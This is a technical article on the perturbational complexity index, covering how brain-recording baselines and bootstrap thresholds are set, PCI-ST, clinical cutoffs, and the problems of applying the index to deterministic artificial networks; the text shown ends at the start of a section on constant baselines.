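# Noise baselines and significance thresholds for perturbational complexity in deterministic networks

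## Why the index needs a baseline and a digital network lacks one

The perturbational complexity index (PCI) measures how complex a brain's response to a brief pulse is. *A Theoretically Based Index of Consciousness Independent of Sensory Processing and Behavior* (Casali et al., 2013) introduced it to gauge a person's level of consciousness without asking them to speak, move or follow instructions. A magnetic coil beside the head delivers the pulse, electrodes on the scalp record the response, and a compression algorithm measures how repetitive the resulting pattern is. People score much higher when awake than in deep sleep or under several common anaesthetics.

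The index is based on theories in which consciousness needs a brain that is integrated, so that its parts affect one another, and differentiated, so that the parts do different things. A response that stays local leaves most of the record blank, and one that sends the same wave everywhere fills the record with copies. Both records compress well and score low. A response scores high only if it spreads widely and varies from place to place, which makes its record hard to compress.

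The index can also be computed on systems other than living brains. Modellers compute it, or close relatives of it, on simulated brains, and Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, applied the same perturb-and-compress logic to small trained agents that move around a grid world. Before compressing a response, however, researchers have to decide which parts of it are real effects of the pulse. In a brain, they base that decision on the spontaneous fluctuations in activity just before the pulse. An artificial network on a digital computer usually has no such fluctuations because it is deterministic, meaning that its weights, input and starting state fix its activity completely and a second run gives the same numbers as the first.

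### Perturb, record, binarize, compress

The experimenter first perturbs the system. In people, the perturbation is transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), a magnetic pulse that makes neurons under the coil fire. In an artificial network, it could be a number added to the activity of some units.

Casali then recorded the first 300 milliseconds after the pulse with 60 scalp electrodes (electroencephalography, or EEG), averaged the recordings across many repeated trials, and estimated which patches of cortex, called "sources", had produced the scalp voltages. The result is the evoked response, the change in activity that the pulse causes. It forms a table with one row per source and one column per moment. For an artificial network, the rows would be units and the columns time steps.

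Binarization turns each value in the table into a 1 if it exceeds a significance threshold and a 0 otherwise. The threshold comes from the baseline, which is the unperturbed activity the experimenter compares the response to.

To compress the table, the analyst sorts the rows by total activity, writes the table out as one long line of digits and counts the patterns in it. Experimenters who stimulate several sites typically keep the highest score, according to *Thermodynamics of consciousness*.

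The count is the Lempel–Ziv complexity, the number of new patterns met while reading a binary string from start to end. The reader of the string keeps extending the current piece for as long as the piece also occurs starting somewhere earlier. The digit that breaks the match closes the piece, and a new one begins. The string 1000110011100111 shows the procedure:

| Piece | Why it ends there |
|---|---|
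| 1 | It is the first digit, so there is nothing to copy |
| 0 | No 0 has come before |
| 001 | 00 occurs from the second digit on, but 001 is new |
| 1001 | 100 opens the string, but 1001 is new |
| 1100111 | The string runs out |

The count is 5. All seven digits of the last piece copy digits 5 to 11 (a copy may overlap the piece it produces), so no new pattern completes the piece, but the algorithm still counts it.

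### Normalizing by source entropy

A raw count is hard to compare between recordings, because longer strings hold more patterns and so do strings with an even mix of ones and zeros. Casali therefore divided the count by the value it would approach for a long random string of the same length and the same share of ones:

PCI = c · log2(L) / (L · H(p))

Here c is the Lempel–Ziv count, L the length of the string and p the share of ones. H(p) is the source entropy:

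H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p)

*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* (Breyton, Fousek and colleagues, 2025) gives the same formula as the ratio of the observed count to the count expected of a random series, which is perhaps easier to remember.

The example string has 9 ones among 16 digits, so p is 0.5625 and H(p) is about 0.989. Its score is 5 × 4 / (16 × 0.989), or about 1.26. Random strings should score 1 only in the limit of long strings, as Casali notes, so a string as short as sixteen digits can score above 1. Scores from small networks or short recordings have the same problem. *Assessing the state of consciousness for individual patients using complex, statistical stimuli* checked the same normalization on random strings with various mixtures of zeros and ones, and the strings did score 1.

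Source entropy is largest, at 1, when ones and zeros are equally common, and falls to 0.47 when 10 percent of the entries are ones. Dividing by it keeps a response from scoring high merely because much of the table is active, so the score depends mainly on how the activity is arranged. The score is undefined for a table of all zeros or all ones, because the source entropy is then zero and the formula divides by it. A brain recording with any response in it does not produce such a table, but a deterministic network easily can.

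### What the baseline does in a brain

The recording before the pulse sets a scale for each channel, limits false positives, and separates what the pulse caused from what would have happened anyway. These three functions are easy to mistake for one because, in a brain, the same few hundred milliseconds of data serve all of them.

Channels differ in how much they fluctuate on their own, so a deflection that would be remarkable in a quiet channel may be routine in one with a strong rhythm. Analysts therefore express each value in units of the ordinary fluctuation, usually the standard deviation of the activity before the pulse. The same method works for simulated brains with built-in noise. *A comprehensive neural simulation of slow-wave sleep and highly responsive wakefulness dynamics* rescales the firing rate of each simulated region using a mean and standard deviation from before the stimulus.

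Next, false positives. The table has a great many cells, and if the threshold lets through 1 percent of ordinary fluctuations, then 1 percent of the cells will hold a 1 even when the pulse does nothing. In a table of 100,000 cells that makes 1,000 spurious ones. One might expect them to do little harm, being so few. In fact they are dangerous, because ones that fall at random are exactly what a compression algorithm cannot compress. If they fall independently, the normalized score of a table with no response in it at all is near 1, above anything Casali measured in an awake person. (Real fluctuations are smoother than that, so the true figure would be lower.)

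Analysts guard against this with a strict threshold and a minimum amount of response. To set the threshold, they build a null distribution, the spread of values they would expect if the perturbation had no effect, and place the threshold far out in its tail. The modellers of slow-wave sleep shuffle the pre-stimulus firing rates across time 500 times and take their threshold from the largest values. For brain recordings, analysts use a bootstrap, which resamples the recorded data many times, for a similar purpose. To ensure a minimum response, the procedure in *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* accepts only tables with a source entropy above 0.08. H(0.01) is 0.081, so the rule admits a table only if it holds more ones than a 1 percent false-positive rate would produce by itself.

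Some modellers set a threshold without using a null distribution. In *Strength-dependent perturbation of whole-brain model working in different regimes*, a value becomes a 1 if it lies more than two standard deviations above the mean of its own simulated series. For normally distributed values, this threshold marks about 2.3 percent of cells whatever the perturbation does, so the result depends heavily on the next step, where the modellers compare the score with a background level from unperturbed simulations.

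The baseline's third job is to help separate what the pulse caused from what the brain would have done anyway. Nobody can rerun the same 300 milliseconds without the pulse, so the recording before the pulse is used instead, on the assumption that the brain would have gone on fluctuating in much the same way. Averaging over trials also helps, because activity that bears no fixed relation to the pulse tends to cancel. The remaining noise shrinks by the square root of the number of trials, so the 150 trials in Casali's worked example reduce it about twelvefold, and the 300 pulses per condition in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Measures of Consciousness?* (Nilsen, Storm and Juel, 2024) reduce it about seventeenfold. In Casali's account, the information left after averaging and thresholding is generated by deterministic interactions within the brain, with little contribution from noise or muscle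 activity.

The baseline and significance threshold are there to separate a deterministic response from the noise in a recording. In a digital network, the response is deterministic to begin with.

### A null distribution of zero width

Determinism does make it simpler to isolate the effect of a pulse. If x(i, t) is the activity of unit i at time t in a run with the pulse, and x₀(i, t) is its activity in an otherwise identical run without it, then the difference d(i, t) = x(i, t) − x₀(i, t) is exactly what the pulse caused. A neurologist can't make this comparison, because once a brain has been stimulated, no one can observe what it would have done without the pulse.

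Without noise, a baseline also can't be used to scale the response or set a significance threshold. However many times the network runs without the pulse, every run is identical, so the difference d between any two is zero. The null distribution for d is therefore a single spike at zero, and its standard deviation is zero, so expressing a response in units of ordinary fluctuation would mean dividing by zero. Every percentile is also zero, so a threshold set at the 99th, or at any other, would count a difference of one part in ten million as significant, just as it would a difference that overturns the network's output.

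With such a threshold, PCI would mostly measure wiring. A cell of the table becomes 1 if the pulse can reach that unit by that time, however faintly, and 0 if it cannot. In a densely connected network, the pulse soon reaches every unit and the table fills with ones. A solid block of ones is about as compressible as a string can be, and if it covers the whole table, the source entropy is zero and PCI is undefined. But many networks use units that output exactly zero unless their input is positive. If such a unit outputs zero in both runs, its cell stays 0. The pattern in the table would then largely reflect which units the input left inactive both with and without the pulse.

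A network's activity is rarely constant, and a language model's units take different values at every word. An experimenter can therefore compute a threshold above zero from the spread of values before the pulse, as in a brain. But that spread reflects how the activity follows the input. It does not measure uncertainty about what the network would have done next, because the network is deterministic. The spread may be a reasonable choice of scale, but the reasoning that justifies a significance test in a brain does not apply to it.

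Exact repetition is also an idealization, since a chatbot asked the same question twice often gives different answers. Most of that variety comes from sampling. A language model computes a score for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then uses a pseudo-random number generator to draw one. Fixing the generator's seed makes the draw repeatable. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes this randomness from small numerical differences that depend on how a server groups its requests and that remain even when the seed is fixed.

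Those differences come from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order depends on how many requests the server processes together. The calculation is repeatable if the batch size stays the same. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, multiplying the same two matrices a thousand times on a graphics processor gives the same bits every time, but changing the batch size can change the result for the same row.

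Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, measured how often batching changes a model's output. They ran the same prompts alone and in batches on vLLM, an engine for serving language models, and compared the complete sets of next-token scores bit for bit. With Llama 3.1 8B in the default mode, the scores matched in 177 of 296 comparisons. In the engine's batch-invariant mode, which is meant to remove the effect, they matched in all 296 for that model but only 193 for Gemma 3 4B. The scores from an engine that Qin and colleagues built matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, so exact repetition is possible.

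The rounding differences seem unlikely to serve as the missing noise, because they depend on the software, the hardware and the load on the server, and they repeat exactly when those repeat. With a threshold of zero, they could also make cells that the pulse never affected count as significant if the experimenter runs the pulse and the baseline at different batch sizes.

The width therefore needs another source, and there are four candidates. A matched run repeats the first run with the same random seed but leaves out the pulse. Breyton and colleagues used one in a simulated brain, where it isolates the effect of the pulse but does not by itself determine how large an effect must be to count. Injected noise gives the network artificial fluctuations, whose size the experimenter has to choose. Variation over inputs treats runs on different prompts or stimuli as if they were trials. Dropout,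 a training technique that switches off units at random, makes every run a little different if left on after training.

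## The bootstrapped baseline in brain recordings

In brain recordings, analysts use a few hundred milliseconds of activity before the pulse to set a significance threshold for thousands of cortical sources at once. In a deterministic network, the baseline would have to come from a matched run, injected noise, varied inputs or dropout instead. Analysts usually call the method a bootstrap, but their accounts differ on what they resample, and that difference would matter a great deal in a deterministic network.

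### From scalp voltages to scaled currents

The procedure starts with many repeated pulses. Casali gave about 200 to 250 per session in the waking and sleep experiments. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, repeated the method in Moscow with pulses 2 to 2.3 seconds apart. They discarded trials with visible artifacts, filtered out eye and muscle activity, and kept 400 milliseconds on either side of each pulse at 362.5 samples per second. Analysts typically average more than 100 trials, according to *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, an international expert review by Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026).

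Scalp voltages mix the activity of many patches of cortex, so the analyst next estimates the currents that produced them. *Probing the Brain's Capacity for Consciousness* (Casali, 2011), a doctoral thesis, models the cortex as 3,004 small current sources and estimates their currents from the voltages at 60 electrodes. Infinitely many current patterns would fit the same voltages, so the method picks one by balancing the fit against the size of the currents and favouring patterns in which neighbouring sources behave alike. It also needs an estimate of the noise at each electrode, taken from the recording before the pulse, so the baseline affects the estimated response before anyone sets a threshold.

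An artificial network needs none of this, because an experimenter can read its units directly. Source estimation affects the scores of brains because it resolves the cortex only to within a few centimetres. Nearby sources therefore tend to have similar rows in the table, which compress well, whereas rows from individually recorded units need not be similar.

Casali then puts the sources on a common scale by subtracting each source's pre-pulse mean and dividing by its pre-pulse variance. The thesis has "variance", but dividing by the standard deviation instead would give the sources equal weight. All the sources will share one threshold, so without scaling, the few that fluctuate most would determine the threshold for the rest.

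### What the analyst shuffles

The 2013 paper mentions a "nonparametric bootstrap-based statistical procedure" in its main text and gives the details in a supplement. The thesis describes in detail a related method, a permutation test, which rearranges the recorded data instead of drawing new samples from it.

Each trial contains equally long periods before and after the pulse. Casali in effect swaps the two periods in each trial with probability 1/2, then averages all the trials and scales the result as before. If the pulse had no effect and the noise is the same before and after it, the swaps should make no systematic difference. Casali repeats this 1,000 times, which gives 1,000 examples of what the average could look like if the pulse did nothing. With 150 trials there are 2^150 ways to choose the swaps, far more than the 1,000 needed.

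Nilsen and colleagues resample only the baseline, which runs from 300 to 50 milliseconds before the pulse. A source counts as active at a given time if its activity exceeds the 99th percentile of the maximum amplitudes in the resampled baselines. This is a bootstrap in the ordinary sense, similar to what the modellers of slow-wave sleep do with simulated firing rates.

The two methods can give different thresholds. Casali swaps only about half the trials, so the shuffled averages still contain roughly half the response on each side of the pulse. This is partly offset because Casali divides by the spread before the pulse, which the response also inflates. Resampling only the baseline keeps the response out of the null distribution.

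Suppose an experimenter runs a deterministic network 150 times with the same pulse and records the difference from a run without it. Before the pulse the difference is always zero, so bootstrapping the baseline gives a threshold of zero, as the previous section described. Swapping gives a nonzero threshold. The scaling must be dropped because it would divide by zero, but the swapped averages still vary because the share of swapped trials differs from shuffle to shuffle. The calculated 99th percentile is about 60 percent of the strongest unit's response at that moment, and it falls towards 50 percent with more runs.

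That threshold has nothing to do with noise. However faint the response, the strongest unit at each moment would always pass, and a unit responding half as strongly would always fail. An experimenter who ran Casali's permutation test on such a network without the scaling might not notice the problem, because the threshold looks usable.

### The largest value in each shuffle

If each of the 3,004 sources had its own 1 percent threshold, about 30 would cross it by chance at any one moment. Sinitsyn and colleagues analyse the window from 8 to 300 milliseconds, which contains roughly 106 moments, so there would be about 3,200 spurious crossings in total.

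To prevent this, Casali takes the largest absolute value among all the sources at each moment in each shuffle. The threshold for that moment is the 99th percentile of these maxima across the 1,000 shuffles. If the pulse did nothing, a source can pass the threshold only if the largest value does, so the chance of even one false positive at that moment is about 1 percent, however many sources there are.

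The analyst can also take the largest value over all sources and all moments together, which protects the whole table at once. The description by Nilsen and colleagues seems closer to this. For noise that is normally distributed and independent from cell to cell, the thresholds are easy to calculate:

| Largest value taken over | Threshold (standard deviations) | Spurious ones expected in the table |
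|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each cell judged alone) | 2.58 | about 3,200 |
| All sources at one moment | 4.65 | about 1 |
| All sources and all moments | 5.53 | about 0.01 |

Guarding against false positives across the whole table makes the test somewhat less sensitive. A response three standard deviations high would count as significant if the analyst judged each cell alone, but not under either of the stricter rules.

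Real sources are far from independent, since all 3,004 come from the same 60 electrodes. The largest of them is therefore less extreme than the largest of 3,004 independent values, and the threshold can be lower than the table suggests. The shuffles account for this automatically because each swap moves the activity of the whole cortex together, which preserves the correlations between sources. A fixed cutoff, such as two standard deviations, does not adjust for the number of sources or how correlated they are.

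Casali tested the combination of source estimation and threshold on responses whose location is already known, and the results matched the expected locations. Stimulating a nerve in the right wrist produced significant activity in the hand area of the left hemisphere, and tones in both ears produced it in the upper part of both temporal lobes.

### The entropy floor

Strict thresholds don't prevent a nearly empty table from getting a very high PCI, and in a sense they make this problem worse. Take a table of 3,004 sources by 106 moments, about 318,000 cells, with a single spurious 1. Written out as one line, it has a Lempel–Ziv count of 3 or 4, depending on where the 1 falls. Its source entropy is only about 0.00006, and normalizing the count by this entropy gives a PCI of 2.8 or 3.7. The highest score that Casali measured in an awake person was 0.67.

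The minimum source entropy of 0.08 guards against this, because an almost empty table reaches it only if at least about 1 percent of its cells are ones. In the thesis, Casali applies this minimum and also requires a signal-to-noise ratio above 1.5. Sinitsyn and colleagues set PCI to 0 when a table falls below the minimum, which they interpret as the pulse having had no significant effect.

If the analyst judges each cell alone, a 1 percent significance level means that 1 percent of cells are expected to be false positives. When the threshold comes from the largest source at each moment, the expected share would reach 1 percent only if all the sources crossed the threshold together, and it would usually be far lower. The threshold is therefore cautious, but it also discards real responses that are very small or very brief.

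Casali's tests with weak pulses suggest that 1 percent is also a reasonable threshold in practice. In five people, he varied the strength of the pulse over the occipital cortex, at the back of the head, and measured the share of significant sources under the coil during the first 50 milliseconds. The share fell to around 1 percent or less when the electric field in the cortex was below 50 volts per metre, and to zero below 40 volts per metre.

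In a deterministic network, the floor would give an empty table a score of 0 instead of an undefined one, which seems right. But source entropy is symmetrical, so a table with 99 percent ones has the same entropy as one with 1 percent. Applied literally, the rule would also give a score of 0 to a network in which the pulse reached every unit. This problem rarely arises in brain recordings because brain responses are rarely so extensive. For a network, it would be safer to apply the floor to the share of ones and to report a nearly full table as saturated, without a score.

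### Scores in people and the 0.31 cutoff

With this way of marking responses, Casali scored 208 sessions from 52 people, 32 healthy and 20 with severe brain injuries. The healthy volunteers received pulses of various strengths at five cortical sites. The patients included people in a vegetative state, who open their eyes but show no sign of awareness; people in a minimally conscious state, who show purposeful behaviour only inconsistently; and people with locked-in syndrome, who are aware but can communicate only by moving their eyes.

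| State | People | Sessions | PCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, awake | 32 | 110 | 0.44–0.67 |
| Healthy, deep sleep or full anaesthesia | 24 | 42 | 0.12–0.31 |
| Healthy, lighter propofol sedation | 6 | 6 | 0.34–0.42 |
| Vegetative state | 6 | 15 | 0.19–0.31 |
| Minimally conscious state | 6 | 15 | 0.32–0.49 |
| Emerged from minimally conscious state | 6 | 14 | 0.37–0.52 |
| Locked-in syndrome | 2 | 4 | 0.51–0.62 |

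The remaining two sessions come from one volunteer, who scored 0.39 while falling asleep and 0.46 in REM sleep, and who reported a dream when woken from REM sleep. Among healthy people, neither the site nor the strength of the pulse significantly affected the score. Casali describes the study as hypothesis-generating, and the patient groups are small, but the gap in scores between awake and unconscious volunteers is wide.

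Casali's stronger pulses are good evidence that the baseline itself is not the main cause of this gap. It could contribute, because a brain in deep sleep makes large slow waves, so the fluctuations before the pulse are larger and a response has to be larger to count as significant. The table would then hold fewer ones, whatever the brain's capacity for complex responses. In one volunteer, a pulse of 90 volts per metre gave a score of 0.51 awake, but in deep sleep it caused only a brief local response and scored 0.21. A pulse of 160 volts per metre in deep sleep then activated much of the cortex for a few hundred milliseconds. This produced plenty of ones, but the score was still only 0.23. Three other sleepers also received stronger pulses, and no session in deep sleep scored above 0.28.

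Casali's thesis provides another, weaker check. Using 116 sessions from 36 people, Casali replaced the Lempel–Ziv count with a different measure of complexity, based on how hard each new stretch of digits is to predict from the digits before it. He also tried the original count on the table with its rows and columns swapped. Both alternatives still separated conscious from unconscious volunteers. All three scores are computed from the same table of ones and zeros, so their agreement shows that the choice of compression matters little, but not whether the choice of threshold matters.

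In 2013 the highest score without consciousness was 0.31 and the lowest in a fully awake healthy person was 0.44, so the right cutoff was debatable. *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity* (Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues, 2016) set the cutoff using 150 people who could later say whether they had been conscious, including healthy people and patients able to communicate, in states from wakefulness to dreaming and anaesthesia. A cutoff of 0.31 separated conscious from unconscious conditions without error.

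Casarotto and colleagues then applied the cutoff to patients who could not communicate. They classed 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (94.7 percent) as conscious, and 9 of 43 patients in a vegetative state. Those nine could not confirm the result, but Casarotto and colleagues suggest that they may retain a capacity for consciousness that does not show in their behaviour.

Sinitsyn and colleagues report that 13 of the 43 vegetative patients formed a separate group whose best score was 0, meaning that no pulse produced a significant response anywhere. Without the entropy floor, some of them might have scored higher than a healthy, awake person.

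Sinitsyn and colleagues also tested the cutoff on 24 patients of their own, using the same equipment and analysts who did not know the diagnoses. Of the minimally conscious patients, 11 of 12 (92 percent) scored above it, as did 4 of 11 vegetative patients. Six months later, one of those four had become minimally conscious and two had not improved. Each patient's score was the highest from all the sites stimulated, but half the patients were stimulated at only one site, which they acknowledge may have made some scores too low. The cutoff is therefore also tied to the number of sites stimulated.

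The main obstacles to clinical use are practical. Ziemann and colleagues point out that the index needs at least 60 electrodes, source modelling and complex statistics, which limits its routine use. A later version, which counts state transitions, doesn't need source modelling. *Lempel Ziv Perturbational Complexity Index*, a public notebook on the European research platform EBRAINS, works through the 2016 calculation, but the user has to supply the source currents. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean a loss of consciousness. Ziemann and colleagues describe a study by Molina and colleagues in which people with schizophrenia, whether first-episode or chronic, scored lower than healthy people.

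### A different rule for brain slices

Researchers have also computed the index on slices of cortex kept alive in a dish, with a different rule for marking a response. In *Impact of GABA_A and GABA_B Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) gave each slice of ferret visual cortex a brief electrical pulse about every 10 seconds and recorded from 16 electrodes. Instead of scalp voltages, they used the combined firing of the neurons near each electrode, estimated from the high-frequency part of the signal.

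The threshold is still the 99th percentile of a bootstrap distribution that represents the baseline, but Barbero-Castillo and colleagues first smooth the averaged response by removing frequencies above 10 Hz. They then count activity as significant only if it stays above the threshold for more than 50 milliseconds. An isolated sample above the threshold is therefore coded as 0 in a slice, though it would be coded as 1 in a brain recording.

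The minimum duration suits this signal because the firing of a small group of neurons fluctuates sharply. A chance burst can cross almost any threshold, but rarely for long, so the condition removes such bursts without raising the threshold for everything else. It also limits which patterns the table can contain. At a sampling rate of 5,000 per second, for example, every run of ones would be more than 250 samples long, and long runs compress well. Scores from slices and from people are therefore not on the same scale, even though both use the 99th percentile and the same compression.

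This does not weaken the study's conclusions, because Barbero-Castillo and colleagues compare slices scored by the same rule. Complexity was higher when a slice's activity was desynchronized, as in a waking brain, than during slow waves like those of sleep. It fell when they blocked inhibition between neurons with drugs, and in a computer model it also fell when they made inhibition too strong.

Anyone who adapts the index to an artificial network could likewise change the rule to suit the recording. A minimum duration might be useful in a network whose activity unfolds over many steps. But it cannot replace a threshold, because in a network without noise, a difference of one part in ten million can last as long as a large one.

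### What a substitute has to replace

The procedure works in brains because of several assumptions, and each of them becomes a decision for the experimenter when the network is deterministic.

One assumption is that the baseline is stationary, so that activity before the pulse is a fair sample of what would have followed without it. Casali explicitly assumes that the noise has the same distribution before and after the pulse. Even in a brain, this is only roughly true. The coil clicks loudly and stimulates nerves in the scalp, and the test would count the brain's reactions to both as part of the response because they occur only after the pulse. Experimenters therefore play noise through earphones to mask the click. A language model's activity changes with each token it reads, even without a pulse, so the activity before the pulse may be a poor baseline for the activity after it.

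The test also treats trials as interchangeable, meaning that any trial could have come at any point in the session and that differences between trials are noise. To help make this true, Nilsen and colleagues score every trial for noisiness and reject about the worst fifth. In an experiment with ten volunteers, Casali removed trials until the baselines of two sessions matched, then compared the sessions by mixing their trials at random. When the settings were the same, only 0.28 percent of the response differed significantly between sessions on the same day, and 0.43 percent between sessions a week apart. Moving the coil to another part of the cortex raised the figure to 11.45 percent. Trials with the same pulse therefore behave like repeated measurements of one response.

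Runs used as trials in a network may differ in more than noise. In their computer model of the slice, Barbero-Castillo and colleagues average over ten simulations that differ in wiring and neuron properties as well as random input. The average describes a type of network, which suits their purpose, but the spread between runs does not measure the noise in any single network. Runs on different prompts raise a similar problem, because the response itself may depend on the prompt.

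Another unstated assumption is that the number of trials is limited. People tire, and the patients in Moscow found it harder to keep their eyes open as the session went on. A few hundred pulses is about the practical limit, and the noise left after averaging keeps the threshold well above zero. Computation has no such natural limit, so in a network with artificial noise the experimenter would have to choose the number of runs, and that choice would also set the threshold.

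Finally, the cutoff of 0.31 is specific to the procedure that produced it. Nilsen and colleagues computed PCI much as others do, and all 12 of their awake volunteers scored above 0.31. They also computed two related measures from brain activity without a pulse, using different settings from earlier work. One volunteer fell below the published cutoff on the first measure and three did on the second, although all were fully conscious. Nilsen and colleagues suggest that differences in equipment, participants or analysis may call for a new cutoff based on local data. Casarotto and colleagues could calibrate their cutoff because people can say afterwards whether they were conscious. Artificial networks have no accepted set of conscious and unconscious cases for calibration, so a network's score above 0.31 has no established meaning, even if the experimenter copies every other step exactly.

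## The version that counts state transitions

*A fast and general method to empirically estimate the complexity of brain* (Comolatti, Pigorini and colleagues, 2019) introduced PCI-ST, a version of the index that counts state transitions, roughly the ups and downs of the response. It takes less than a second to compute, compared with about four and a half minutes per session for the original. It also doesn't need estimates of the cortical sources or the bootstrap that sets one threshold for all of them. Having no bootstrap or null distribution seems to suit it to a deterministic network, but it still uses the recording before the pulse in two places, and neither step works when that recording is constant.

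Comolatti and colleagues dropped the single threshold because it works poorly on raw scalp recordings. The scalp mixes signals from many sources, so a fast oscillation is often superimposed on a larger, slower wave. As long as the slow wave keeps the signal above the threshold, every value becomes a 1 and the fast oscillation doesn't appear in the table. PCI-ST detects rises and falls at many scales instead of binarizing the response.

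### From components to transitions

The calculation starts from the trial-averaged response, with each channel's pre-pulse mean subtracted. A singular value decomposition then splits this response into principal components, each a fixed weighted mix of channels with its own time course. Channels that rise and fall together end up in the same component, so a wave that reaches every channel in the same form produces only one component, however many electrodes record it.

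The analyst keeps enough components to account for at least 99 percent of the response's strength. Some of these may be little stronger after the pulse than before it, so Comolatti and colleagues drop any component whose signal-to-noise ratio, which compares its strength after the pulse with its strength before, is 1.1 or less.

Each remaining component is a single signal whose amplitude varies over time. The analyst computes the difference in amplitude between every two moments of the response and does the same for the baseline. A threshold ε then divides the pairs of moments into near and far. In effect, the analyst takes each moment of the response as a reference and counts how often, over the whole response, the signal comes within ε of its value at that moment or leaves that range. The average count over all reference moments is the number of state transitions for that ε.

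The score of component n is the largest weighted difference between response and baseline that any threshold gives:

ΔNST(n) = T · max over ε of [NST_res(ε) − k · NST_base(ε)]

PCI-ST = ΔNST(1) + ΔNST(2) + … + ΔNST(N)

NST_res and NST_base are the average numbers of transitions per pair of moments in the response and the baseline, T is the number of samples in the response, and N is the number of components kept. The weight k sets how heavily baseline transitions count against the response. Multiplying by T makes the score grow with response length but leaves it largely independent of the sampling rate.

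The study's code, which renzocom published as *PCIST (Python and Matlab)*, has different time windows for scalp recordings and for electrodes inside the brain, but the other settings are the same:

| Setting | Magnetic pulse, scalp electrodes | Electric pulse, electrodes in the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 400 to 50 ms before the pulse | 250 to 50 ms before the pulse |
| Response | 0 to 300 ms after it | 10 to 600 ms after it |
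| Response strength kept | 99 percent | 99 percent |
| Minimum signal-to-noise ratio | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Weight k | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Number of threshold steps | 100 | 100 |

With k at 1.2, a component adds to the score only if, at some threshold, the response has more than 1.2 times as many transitions as the baseline. At small thresholds, noise produces many transitions in both, and the penalty for baseline transitions cancels those in the response. At thresholds larger than any baseline fluctuation there is no penalty, so the search tends to settle just above the noise. The baseline therefore still influences the threshold, even though the method doesn't compute a percentile.

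### Performance in patients, volunteers and rodents

Comolatti and colleagues first tested PCI-ST on 382 sessions from 108 healthy people. It averaged 47.9 during wakefulness and 14.2 during dreamless sleep or anaesthesia. A randomly chosen waking session had a 99.8 percent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen unconscious one, compared with 99.5 percent for the original index. Scores from the two versions correlated at 0.82.

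This test slightly favours the new version. In the preprint, Comolatti and colleagues say they set k to 1.2 because that value best separated conscious from unconscious conditions, so they tuned the index on the kind of data they tested it on. The advantage is probably small, since accuracy stayed stable when they varied the parameters.

The patients are a harder test because their scores were not used to set the cutoff. Of 49 minimally conscious patients, 45 scored above it, a sensitivity that Comolatti and colleagues give as 91.9 percent. They call this comparable to the original index, which detected 36 of 38 such patients, and the difference is too small to favour either version. All 16 conscious patients with brain injuries also scored above the cutoff. Among 43 patients in a vegetative state, PCI-ST found high complexity in the same nine as the original index and in four more, and nobody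 can say whether those four are errors.

The new version also works with fewer electrodes. With 19 electrodes instead of 60, it still detected 44 of the 49 minimally conscious patients, and with eight it detected 84 percent of them. It can be computed from electrodes inside the brain too, where an electric pulse makes no click and doesn't stimulate nerves in the scalp. In nine people with epilepsy, the score was lower in sleep than in wakefulness at all 42 stimulation sites, by 47 percent on average.

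Psilocybin, the active compound in hallucinogenic mushrooms, is a useful comparison because it changes baseline activity. *TMS-EEG and resting-state EEG applied to altered states of consciousness* reports that the drug made spontaneous activity more diverse in 22 volunteers when their eyes were closed, but it did not significantly change PCI or PCI-ST. Both versions seem to exclude spontaneous diversity from the score reasonably well, at least for changes of this size.

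The best settings for diagnosis may differ from the defaults. *Application of Fast Perturbational Complexity Index to the Diagnosis and Prognosis* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports PCI-ST for 181 patients and 30 healthy people, computed with different response window lengths and delays, sampling rates and frequency bands. The score still worked at 250 samples per second. Restricting the signal to oscillations of 9 to 12 cycles per second gave the best results, both for diagnosis and for predicting the patients' condition a year later. Artificial networks have no known equivalent of this band, so filtering their activity requires a different reason for choosing a band.

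Experiments on rodents give similar results to those on people. Arena, Comolatti and colleagues (2021), in *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation*, stimulated the motor cortex of rats and found highly complex responses in wakefulness and far simpler ones under propofol or sevoflurane. Claar, Rembado and colleagues (2023), in *Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice*, found a similar change under isoflurane. They traced the late part of the waking response to signals that travel from the cortex to the thalamus and back. This part disappeared under anaesthesia, so the circuit's activity changed as well as the complexity score.

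### A score without a ceiling

The original index is normalized so that a long random string scores about 1. PCI-ST has no such reference value. It adds up transitions over components. More channels allow more components, and a response that fluctuates for twice as long has about twice as many transitions.

Simulated brains show how much the values can vary. In *Nonequilibrium brain dynamics elicited as the origin of perturbative complexity*, Stikvoort, Pérez-Ordoyo and colleagues (2025) fitted models of 90 brain regions to brain scans of individual people. They then applied a pulse, a temporary change to one region that pushed it towards oscillating by itself. The equation for each region includes a noise term, so the baseline activity before the pulse fluctuates, as in a real brain.

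| Models fitted to | Mean PCI-ST |
|---|---|
| Healthy controls | 130 |
| Minimally conscious patients | 122 |
| Patients in a vegetative state | 116 |
| Sleep volunteers, awake | 173 |
| The same volunteers in deep sleep | 131 |

The scores fall in the expected order within each data set, but comparisons between data sets mean little, since the models of deep sleep score about the same as the models of healthy controls. All the models also score far above the 47.9 that Comolatti and colleagues measured in people who were awake. An artificial network that scored 130 would therefore not be more complex than a human brain in any useful sense. Its score could be compared only with scores from the same network, or a very similar one, recorded over the same number of units and time steps.

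### When the baseline is constant

A deterministic network has an exactly constant baseline in two situations. In the first, its input is constant and its activity has settled before the pulse. In the second, the experimenter analyses the difference between runs with and without the pulse, which is zero until the pulse arrives. No published study seems to have examined PCI-ST with a constant baseline, but its behaviour follows from the formula.

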